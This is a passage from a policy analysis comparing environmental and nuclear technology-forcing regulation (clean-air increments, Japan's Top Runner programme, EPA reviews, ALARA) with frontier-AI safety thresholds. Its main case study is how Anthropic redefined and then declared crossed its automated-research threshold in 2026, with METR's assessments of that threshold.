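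The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), a federal district court ruled that the EPA could not approve plans that allowed significant deterioration in clean areas, because the Act's stated purpose was to "protect and enhance" the nation's air quality. The Supreme Court split evenly the following year, which left the ruling in place. The EPA then wrote regulations to carry it out, and Congress replaced them with a detailed programme in 1977.

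The programme requires large new plants in clean areas to use the best available control technology, chosen through the review that the EPA later organised as the top-down method. Congress also capped the total increase in pollution above a baseline. For sulphur dioxide, it set the permitted increase, or "increment", at a yearly average of 20 micrograms per cubic metre in most clean areas and 2 in large national parks and wilderness areas. The national limit at the time was 80.

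Suppose a region starts at 10 micrograms. The national limit alone would let industry add 70, but the 1977 programme allows an increment of only 20, which all new plants have to share. If the first plant adds 15, only 5 are left for later plants. Requiring the best technology makes each plant use less of the increment. The increment caps the plants' combined pollution, because without it, enough plants with excellent filters could still raise pollution to the national limit.

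The economist Peter Pashigian analysed the votes in Congress on the clean-air programme and argued in 1985 that representatives of older industrial areas supported it partly to slow the movement of factories to the South and West. A cap on increases is hardest on the last to arrive, which in AI would be new developers.

### The third way to meet a threshold

In the model, a developer whose risk is over the threshold can improve its safeguards, which raises e, or release a less capable AI system, which lowers a. In practice, it can also lower its estimate of a. If it can't achieve the safeguards it needs and holding back the system would be ruinous, changing the estimate is by far the easiest option.

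Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, described earlier, fits this well. The old policy's next thresholds were generally understood to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes. The company's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic, and he also felt pressure to find that the safeguards were on track.

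He contrasts this with an earlier goal of making it hard for users to get around the filters for chemical and biological weapons. That goal was difficult but achievable, and many teams at the company worked together to meet it. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. A technology-forcing rule has to be both too, and a threshold may be both one year but not the next as models improve.

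A regulator could reduce this pressure by having someone other than the developer determine whether a threshold has been crossed. It could also reduce the consequences of that finding, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its general commitment to pause.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold in 2026

Anthropic defined this threshold in three different ways in less than five months. It published each version and gave its reasons.

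| Date | When the threshold counts as crossed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year | This was a "working" definition |
| 2 April | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation, and the trend could lead to even greater acceleration | To match the original intent better, mostly by clarifying it |
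| 8 July | As in April, except that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped significantly, and greater acceleration must seem likely | To exclude cases in which AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) compared the model's abilities with a fixed historical period, which outsiders could look up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this period with an imaginary present in which AI does not contribute much to research. The new comparison is closer to what the company wanted to know, but outsiders can't observe this imaginary present and even the company has to guess what it would be like.

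A hypothetical example illustrates the July change. Suppose that models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. This year they would have improved by only 6 without AI's help, because the easy ideas have run out, but with AI's help they improve by 12. This meets the April test for speed because AI has doubled progress from 6 to 12. Under the July wording, progress would also have to reach 20, twice the old rate. Anthropic did not want cases like this to count, since the pace might well stay level, and it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

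That reasoning is sensible, but both July changes made the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic made them when it was already close to crossing it. The following month, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also acknowledged that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

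According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That fits METR's conclusion that the company's mid-July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. The public statement matched the company's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how uncertain that estimate was. Other parts of the report were less reassuring. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks.

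A figure of 1.97 against a limit of 2 is similar to a car's rating of 22.5 miles per gallon, but a single estimate near a limit might be a coincidence. Sallee and Slemrod could infer manipulation because they had data on many cars and could see that too many were on one side of the line.

METR (2026) had already found problems with an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic had released the model in question. It objected that the company had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Counting the missing answer as a "no" may well have been an honest mistake, but it made the risk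 look lower.

### How fast is twice as fast?

By autumn, the estimates were rising quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in the document accompanying one Anthropic model to about 1.7 in the document for another, and then to about 1.9 in METR's work. The last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that there had been a single jump with no lasting change in pace. A regulator that tested only released models would be missing the same evidence.

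METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reported that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. An index combining many benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI, but described this figure as subjective. The baseline was also debatable, because a slow period before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

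Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, but a regulator enforcing a threshold would need to see the evidence.

The answer also depends heavily on what the company measures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how overall progress could still be only twice as fast. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If growth in computing power doesn't speed up, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments.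 In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

A company that set its threshold at a doubling of researchers' speed would have crossed it long before one that set it at a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic has a good reason to use progress, since faster progress brings new dangers sooner. But when plausible measures give values from 1.1 to 12, whoever chooses the measure largely decides whether a limit of 2 has any effect.

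### The November declaration

Zinner reports that in early November, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic used a second amendment to make the declaration described earlier, which it based on its expectations and overall pace "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

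Anthropic declared the threshold crossed four months after rewording it, which counts against the most cynical reading of the July changes, that the company reworded the threshold to avoid ever crossing it. It based the declaration on what it expected to happen, although the wording allowed it to wait for clearer evidence from its current models. The declaration is consistent with Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once an honest finding no longer triggered a pause.

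There are other explanations, though. METR had just published its own estimate of about two. Investors can also sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus, so in this case Anthropic had a strong financial reason to disclose too much rather than too little. Securities law may have influenced the disclosure more than the safety policy did. If so, a government that wants honest findings should penalize developers for hiding a crossing as well as limit the consequences of admitting one.

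The finding committed Anthropic to little, partly because its consequences were unclear. If a model is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses this threshold, Anthropic's policy requires the company to delay in certain situations and to have outside experts review any risk report with significant redactions. But the company based its declaration on the pace of its research, and had written the day before that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. It could therefore argue that the threshold had been met but that it still had no highly capable model.

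### Doing the minimum under a best-available rule

A best-available rule gives developers less reason to argue about how dangerous their models are, because they have to use the same safeguards either way. They would still have other ways to do as little as possible.

If the regulator writes a list of safeguards, a company can install everything on the list and stop there. Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 security standard is a mild example. The company put much of its effort into a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which would slow down anyone trying to steal the model weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it took effort away from many small, dull improvements. Anthropic was not trying to evade the standard, but a company that was could install a monitoring system and assign too few people to read its alerts.

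A performance-based rule avoids the list but gives developers a test to aim at. Suppose a regulator requires misuse filters to block 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests, and a developer trains its filter on very similar requests. The filter scores 99 percent on the test but stops only 95 percent of real attempts. Because 5 percent of attempts get through instead of 1 percent, the residual risk is five times what the regulator believes. In the model, when a is 0.005, that risk is 0.00025, two and a half times the threshold. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping its test requests secret and changing them often. A developer under a threshold would have the same incentive to tune its filter, since it also has to show how much risk its safeguards remove.

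Developers could also dispute what their competitors have achieved. Anthropic's current policy contains a small best-available rule. The company promises a "significant effort" to do at least as well as a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and it could match it at a similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. The promise also depends on evidence that competitors may keep secret, and on the company's own view of its costs. A government could demand the evidence and set a deadline, but developers would still argue that a rival's method does not suit their model, much as factory owners argue that their plants are unusual.

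The more serious weakness of a best-available rule is that total risk grows with the number of models, even if no developer games the rule. Suppose that 20 models each have a residual risk of 0.00005 a year. If the risks are independent, the total is about 0.001 a year, ten times the threshold for a single model. A threshold applied to each model separately has the same weakness, and could permit twice that total in this example. Only a limit on total risk, like the increments for clean air, would prevent this. Adding the risks may overstate the problem for misuse, because 200 would-be attackers do not become 4,000 when there are 20 models to choose from. But they could try each model until they found the one with the weakest filter.

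Growth in the power of each model is harder to dismiss. If a doubles every year from 0.005, it reaches 0.01 after one year and 0.04 after three. If safeguards still remove 99 percent of the risk, the residual risk grows from half the threshold to four times the threshold, even though every developer has complied. To keep the residual risk constant, the share that safeguards miss would have to halve each year, so they would need to remove 99.5 percent after one year and about 99.9 percent after three. The regulator would have to tighten its safeguard requirement at the same pace.

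## How the required level rises, and why it can stall

A standard that has to keep pace with more dangerous models needs a ratchet, a mechanism that tightens it as performance improves and does not loosen it. Japan ties its energy standards to the best product on the market. American and European environmental laws require regulators to review standards every few years. Other laws use phrases such as "state of the art", whose meaning can change without an amendment.

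### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan started its Top Runner programme in 1998 with 11 kinds of product, including cars and air conditioners. It now covers 32, according to *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (Kim, 2025). For each product, the government measures the models on sale to find the most efficient one. The official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), explains that a committee then adds an allowance for the technical progress it expects, and manufacturers have three to ten years to reach the resulting level. Setting a standard generally takes about a year and a half.

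A manufacturer only has to meet the standard on average, weighted by sales. Suppose the best refrigerator uses 400 kilowatt-hours a year, and the committee sets the standard at 380 because it expects progress. A company that sells equal numbers of a 340 model and a 420 model would comply. The IEA's *Top Runner Programme* notes that Japan does not ban products that miss the standard. A company whose average falls short can face public criticism, then an order, and finally a fine of up to a million yen, a trivial amount for a carmaker.

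The committee does not always base the required level on the most efficient product. It leaves out models with unproven safety and reliability, models that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image, and some models that depend on an unusual technology with a tiny market share. It still considers these models when it estimates future progress. An AI regulator would need a similar policy for a promising misuse filter that one developer had used for only two months.

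Kim compares the improvements that the government expected with what happened.

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Vending machines | 2005–2012 | 33.9% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Electric rice cookers | 2003–2008 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
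| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

Small air conditioners did not beat expectations, although Kim writes that every category did. The 48.8 percent increase for cars is in kilometres per litre, which means that a car burns about 33 percent less fuel per kilometre.

These impressive results don't show how much of the improvement the programme caused. Yearly figures from Doi (2017) show the average new car improving from 12.3 kilometres per litre in 1995 to 18.3 in 2010. Almost half of that gain came in the last three years, when hybrids were becoming popular and the government was offering tax cuts and subsidies for efficient cars. Targets that an industry beats by a factor of two may also have been too easy. To judge what will be possible, the committee relies partly on manufacturers, who have an obvious reason to be pessimistic.

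### Reviews on a schedule

US law on toxic air pollution requires the EPA to review each technology-based standard at least every eight years and to revise it "as necessary", considering new techniques. The EPA does not have to recalculate the floor, the average of the best-performing 12 percent of plants. Environmental groups argued that it did, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2008 and again in 2013.

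In the earlier example of 50 plants, the six cleanest emitted 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 grams of a toxic metal per tonne of product, so the floor was their average, 5 grams. If every dirtier plant then improved to exactly 5, the best six would emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 grams, an average of 4. If the EPA made 4 the new floor and all the plants complied, the next floor would be 3.5, and the one after that about 3.2. The floor would keep falling towards the cleanest plant's 2 grams, even if nobody invented anything and the EPA never considered the cost. Industry feared this outcome. The courts' reading prevents it, but also means that the only automatic part of the standard works just once.

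Scheduled reviews can raise the required level only if the agency carries them out. In 2017, after community groups sued, a federal judge ordered the EPA to complete overdue reviews for about 20 categories of plant. A completed review may also leave the standards unchanged. The EPA reviewed its standards for coal-fired power stations in 2020 and decided not to tighten them. It reviewed them again in 2024 and cut the limit on particles from existing plants by two-thirds, then proposed in 2025, under a new president, to restore the old limit. Requiring reviews therefore does not stop a regulator from weakening a standard, which the law has to prohibit separately.

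The water standards have stalled for much longer. Congress told the EPA to review its limits on industrial wastewater at least every five years and to revise them if appropriate. The EPA has written standards for 59 industries. In 2022 the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, found that the EPA had not updated about two-thirds of them in more than 30 years. The standard for oil refineries dated from 1985.

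Part of the explanation is how the EPA chose which standards to revise. It had based the standards on technology, but in 2012 the GAO found that the agency screened industries mainly by how hazardous their discharges were, and had little information at that stage about whether treatment had improved. An industry with moderately harmful wastewater could therefore drop out of the process even if a much better filter had come onto the market.

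Courts have helped only occasionally. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could decide whether to base these reviews on technology, which made it hard for outsiders to force the agency to act. In 2015 the EPA updated its rule for coal-fired power stations after 33 years, but for two kinds of wastewater it again chose settling ponds, the technique it had relied on in 1982. Another court struck those parts down in 2019 because the EPA's own evidence showed that the ponds worked poorly and that better techniques were available. In June 2025 the court that had decided the 2008 case told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to update the standards for several industries, because the agency had not properly considered advances in treatment.

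Under American water law, permits last up to five years, and a renewed permit generally can't contain weaker limits than the old one. This rule protects past gains but doesn't produce new ones if the national standard never changes.

The European Union has had similar delays. It published a reference document on the best available techniques for the textile industry in 2003 and did not adopt the conclusions that replaced it until December 2022. The eight-year goal in the 2024 directive is an attempt to shorten such delays.

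In all these cases, the old standard stays in force if the regulator does nothing, so companies that can easily meet it benefit from delay. A legislature could reverse this by making a standard tighten by a fixed amount on a set date unless the regulator finds a good reason to stop it. Eight years is also far too long for AI. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy in less than three years.

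### Wording that moves by itself

A legislature can avoid outdated numbers by leaving numbers out of the law. In 1978 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a law that required nuclear plants to take precautions according to the state of science and technology. Opponents of a reactor at Kalkar had argued that this wording was too vague. The court replied that open wording let protection keep up with new knowledge, while fixed rules could freeze it at one level.

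The European Union's data protection law works similarly. It requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate security, considering the state of the art and the cost, but does not specify how to store passwords. A German regulator was still able to fine the chat service Knuddels €20,000 in 2018, without any amendment to the law, after hackers stole passwords that the company had stored as plain text.

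But it was an easy case, because security experts had warned for decades against storing passwords this way. The wording is less helpful when only one leading company has adopted a better method. That method might become compulsory for everyone next month or in five years, and companies may find out only when a regulator or a court decides that one of them was too slow. A regulator with few staff will bring few cases, so the required level can stall here as well, although this is harder to notice than with a rule dated 1985. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses the phrase "state of the art", so much depends on how actively the Commission enforces it.

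### The penalty for doing better

Ratchets have a side effect that economists first studied in Soviet factories. Managers received a bonus for beating the production target, but beating it raised the next year's target, so they learned not to beat it by much.

Martin Weitzman analysed this "ratchet effect" in 1980. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of b for each unit above the target, and the planner raises the next target by a share λ of the excess. An extra unit earns b today, but it also raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each increase reduces a later bonus. If the manager discounts the future at a rate of r per year, the lost bonuses have a present value of b × λ/(r + λ), so the extra unit is worth only b × r/(r + λ). With a bonus of $100, a discount rate of 10 percent and a planner who adds half of any excess to the target, the manager loses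 about $83 in later bonuses and gains only about $17 overall.

A company under a best-available rule is in a similar position, since a regulator that sees a better safeguard may require it. A sketch with two periods gives the condition for revealing one. Let G be what the company gains this year by revealing the improvement, C the extra cost of the stricter rule next year, p the chance that the regulator tightens the rule as a result, and d the discount factor. The company should reveal the improvement only if

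G > d × p × C.

Suppose an AI developer finds a much better way to monitor its models. Announcing it would bring in $4 million from cautious customers this year. If the regulator then required the method for every model, complying would cost the developer $10 million more next year than using the method only where it thinks doing so is worthwhile. With the discount factor d at 0.9, the discounted cost is $9 million if the regulator is certain to act, so the developer keeps quiet. If there is only a 40 percent chance that the regulator will act, the expected cost is $3.6 million, so the developer announces the method.

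A regulator that tightens its standard more reliably may therefore see fewer improvements. It could promise to delay the stricter rule. With a ten-year delay, the discounted cost would fall to about $3.5 million and the announcement would be profitable. The long lead times in Japan's programme probably help in this way, but in AI a ten-year delay would defeat the purpose of tightening the standard.

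Another remedy is to base each company's standard on what the others achieve, an idea the economist Andrei Shleifer developed in 1985. A company then can't raise its own standard by doing well. But this works only if the companies don't coordinate, and a handful of frontier developers would find it fairly easy to coordinate.

American car emissions rules are a warning that the required level can stall. In 1988 the economist Dennis Yao modelled them as a game over two periods. The industry knows better than the regulator how hard it is to reduce emissions, and the regulator sets the second standard after seeing how much progress the industry has made. The industry therefore has a reason to invest less in research at first, so that the regulator concludes further cuts would be difficult. This strategy works best if the carmakers hold back together.

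Yao's paper is theoretical, but governments have accused carmakers of doing roughly this. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The defendants settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement.

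### When a company wants a stricter rule

A company that is ahead of its competitors may want the rule to tighten. Steven Puller showed in 2006 that when only a few firms compete, one can gain by revealing an innovation because the regulator will then impose it on all of them. The stricter rule costs the innovator money, but possibly less than it costs its rivals.

This adds a term to the condition. If rivals' higher costs bring the innovator an extra profit of R, the innovator should reveal the improvement when G + d × p × (R − C) is greater than zero. In the monitoring example, suppose R is $7 million. Even if the regulator is certain to act, the developer gains $1.3 million overall, which is $4 million now minus a discounted net loss of $2.7 million.

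In frontier AI, the required level could rise or stall. The companies are few enough to hold back together, but they compete fiercely and have little reason to spare each other expense. A developer is more likely to push for a stricter rule if its safeguard is hard for others to copy. If they can copy it easily, R is small, even though those safeguards would benefit society most.

Independent suppliers have a simpler incentive, because a stricter rule brings them customers. A 1960 California law required carmakers to fit exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two suitable devices. The carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved four devices, all from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers found they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

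A company that sells misuse filters could do something similar in AI by showing a regulator that its product blocks dangerous requests more often than the developers' own filters do. This would be harder for safeguards that work inside a developer's systems, such as protection of model weights or monitoring of internal research, because an outsider can't test them without the developer's permission. A supplier that depends on five or six large customers might also hesitate to embarrass them. And suppliers exaggerate, so the regulator would still have to run its own tests.

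### A ratchet without a stopping point

Stalling is the more common problem, but the required level can also keep rising for too long. People who argue this have mainly cited an American nuclear rule that the government is now dismantling.

A worker at an American nuclear plant may receive a radiation dose of at most 5 rem a year. The plant must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that operators must keep trying to lower doses even when they are already within the limits. This duty rests on a model in which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. Under this model every reduction has some benefit, so the duty is limited only by what is reasonably achievable.

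The combined radiation dose that workers receive at a typical American reactor has fallen by roughly nine-tenths since the early 1980s. The dispute is about what this cost. The engineer Jack Devanney argued in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that ALARA prevents nuclear power from ever being cheap, because if a new design made it cheaper than coal, regulators could decide that operators could afford more protection, and would keep adding requirements until the advantage was gone.

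Devanney identifies a real weakness in a duty that depends on what a company can afford, but the evidence for such a large effect is poor. In a 2020 study of American reactor costs in *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. These findings do not rule out a large effect, because regulation can also raise engineering and supervision costs, and the study did not separate the effect of ALARA from that of other rules.

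President Trump sided with the critics and in May 2025 ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both ALARA and the proportional model. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the Energy Department removed ALARA from its own regulations that year without public rulemaking. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its rules too and invited comments until 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The NRC expected to finalise the change within months, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. In late August, Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, still described the change as yet to come.

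The NRC objects mostly to how people have applied the duty, which it says they have often done "without a reasonable stopping point". Operators fear enforcement, so they tend to adopt any available way to reduce doses without asking whether it is worth the money. They differ widely in how much they will spend, but they generally spend well above what the NRC considers worthwhile. The industry told the agency that "reasonable" is too subjective. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC considered simply clarifying the word but concluded that this probably wouldn't work.

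Under the proposal, a plant's duties would begin at fixed doses. It would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the individual doses of those who might receive more than 0.5. Below the 5-rem limit, it could reject further precautions by showing that they would cost too much. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. At $5,200 per person-rem, the plant could leave out a $100,000 shield that would save 10 person-rem, because it would cost $10,000 for each one. If the shield cost $40,000, or $4,000 per person-rem, the plant could not reject it as too expensive.

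This is a sensible way to give a ratchet a stopping point, but the NRC could have kept ALARA and added the price to it. It has used such a price since 1975, when its guidance on reactor emissions included a figure of $1,000. In 2021 it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that an operator must take reasonable measures but need not reach the lowest possible dose, and it still describes the duty that way.

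The NRC also still accepts the proportional model, because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It cites research suggesting that if a safe dose exists, it is no higher than 1 rem. Under the proportional model, a worker who receives 4 rem a year runs about eight times the added risk of one who receives 0.5 rem, and both doses are within the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the limits have not changed and that the agency is only removing ambiguity. That is mostly true of the limits for workers, although the proposal would allow exceptions to some of them. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the proposal would also raise the dose limits for radioactive emissions.

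Outside groups are divided over the change. The American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, argues that ALARA was meant to balance costs against benefits but has become a drive to minimise doses. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for the change.

The NRC's cost estimate does not support the claim by ALARA's strongest critics that ALARA made nuclear power expensive. The agency expects its whole proposal to save the industry about $9.53 million a year. The United States has more than 90 large reactors, so each would save only about $100,000 a year, even if hospitals and other users of radioactive material saved nothing. Savings on new designs may be larger, because the estimate leaves out benefits that the agency could not quantify and existing plants can keep their current programmes.

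AI regulators should therefore decide on the stopping point when they write the rule. This will be difficult because nobody has an equivalent of the person-rem for misuse filters. Without one, a cautious developer might keep adding safeguards that achieve little, while a careless one could claim that every improvement was unreasonable.

### Anthropic's promise to match its competitors

Anthropic's promise, described earlier, to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard is one small way the required level can rise. Williams and Freund call the promise a valuable addition that supports a race to the top, and they encourage other companies to copy it.

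The promise applies only to the risks Anthropic prioritizes, and it covers only safeguards that a competitor has already put into use, so a research paper alone is not enough.

It also applies only if Anthropic can match the safeguard for about what the competitor paid, or less. This condition is unusual because it ignores how much risk the money removes. An American permit writer, by contrast, asks whether removing a tonne of pollution costs about what other plants have paid. For example, OpenAI's new training monitor adds about 20 percent to the computing power OpenAI needs. If Anthropic could achieve the same with 20 percent more computing power, the condition would be met, however small the benefit. But if Anthropic's systems were built differently and needed 40 percent more, it could decline, even if the monitor prevented a great deal of harm.

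Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the new policy stops a release, and that if Anthropic tries to match a competitor and fails, it can go ahead anyway. That is a fair description of the promise to match competitors. The policy's stronger commitment, to delay Anthropic's most capable models until the company has caught up, does not apply if even one competitor with such models has not contained the risk.

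Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether these commitments apply. Much depends on whether developers would publicly describe their best safeguards, knowing that doing so could help raise the requirements.

So far, AI companies have described quite a lot about their safety measures. In early 2025, Anthropic published a paper on its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it later used against biological and chemical weapons. It reported that they raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running it by 23.7 percent. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the cost of its training monitor. Companies gain from this openness because it helps them attract researchers and customers and influence future rules.

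Publishing safeguards has also begun to commit companies to them. Anthropic now promises to keep its filters at least as robust as those first classifiers. When one of its risk reports describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or record noteworthy changes. In California, a developer can be fined for not using a safeguard included in its published framework. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise it to promise "appropriate monitoring" and leave out the details.

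What developers have published so far is only weak evidence of how they would behave under a best-available rule, because they published most of it when no regulator could turn it into a requirement for their next model. Under such a rule, they would probably still publish general methods, which bring most of the credit, but be more careful about releasing the performance and cost figures a regulator would need most. Anthropic's policy already allows it to redact trade secrets and anything that might help an attacker, and these two grounds could justify withholding a great deal. A regulator would need the power to inspect safeguards confidentially, as well as help from suppliers and from competitors who want a stricter rule.

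### Tightening a threshold

Governments can tighten thresholds too, but usually for different reasons. The EPA must review its national limits on common air pollutants every five years with the help of an independent scientific committee. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when setting these limits. As evidence of harm accumulated, the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

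These reviews can stall as well. The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged for 30 years, until a lawsuit forced it to complete a review. It then cut the limit by 90 percent. By then, scientists had long known that lead harmed children at much lower levels than the old limit assumed.

A risk threshold changes when scientists learn more about the harm. One advantage over a best-available rule is that a company can invent a better filter without bringing a stricter limit on itself. However, the company may have a reason to hide evidence of harm. An AI developer could safely publish a new safeguard, but it might be reluctant to publish a test showing that its models were more dangerous than people thought.

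The procedures for changing AI thresholds are still much looser. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It doesn't have to invite comments or show that the new threshold is at least as strict as the old one. In California, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion are part of the statute, so only the legislature can change them.

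## What counts as the best available AI safety method

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to meet the "state of the art" in central parts of their safety work, such as testing models and modelling risks. The Code defines the phrase as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology", but it does not explain how to identify that forefront. Two developers with different misuse filters could therefore both claim to meet the standard.

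*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) is a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a think tank. It argues that developers' practices alone cannot determine which methods are the state of the art. Under its proposal, a method qualifies once a wider group of experts, including academics and civil society, has tested the claims for it. A filter that every developer uses might therefore not qualify. Anyone can advance the state of the art if their evidence holds up, for example because other researchers reproduce the result, so a university's monitoring method could qualify before any developer uses it.

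The memo suggests three criteria, which The Future Society explains in a summary with the same title (2026). The first is availability, meaning that developers could feasibly adopt the measure. The inventor would not always have to publish it in full, because some safeguards stop working once attackers know the details.

The second criterion, proportionality, requires a measure on the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". Suppose filter A stops 90 percent of attacks and adds 1 percent to a developer's computing costs, filter B stops 80 percent and also adds 1 percent, and filter C stops 95 percent and adds 5 percent. Filter B is off the frontier because A stops more attacks at the same cost. A and C are both on it, so a regulator still has to choose between them. The memo would allow a greater burden where the risk is high or uncertain. But the risks from frontier AI are nearly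 always uncertain, so this could favour the most expensive option every time.

The third criterion is verifiability. Independent experts must be able to check the claims, which usually requires clear documentation and reproducible results. The EU's definition of best available techniques for factories has no such criterion, probably because inspectors can measure a factory's emissions.

Under the process the memo proposes, experts would look for gaps in current practice, and anyone could then submit evidence for a measure that fills one. A panel of independent scientists would help the EU AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, decide whether the measure meets the criteria. The office would list accepted measures in a register and restrict access to sensitive details. If it updated the register each time it accepted a measure, the required level could rise much faster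 than it does for factories, whose reference documents take years to revise.

Experts can agree about safeguards up to a point. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Three measures did best across all four risk areas in the survey: sharing reports of safety incidents, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 percent of the experts backed outside audits and 51 to 84 percent backed filtering. These answers are two years old and predate the filters that Anthropic built for its ASL-3 standard. They also concern which kinds of measure are worth having, while a regulator enforcing a best-available rule would need to know how good an audit or a filter has to be.

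### Accepted, proven or merely known

German law uses separate phrases for three levels of technical progress. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, defines the lower two. The highest is the nuclear standard from the Kalkar case, which Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I* quotes as "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The last column of the table shows what each level might mean for monitoring AI models.

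| Level | What puts a method at this level | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted good practice | Most practitioners accept it after trying it in the field | Keeping logs of what models do and reviewing them |
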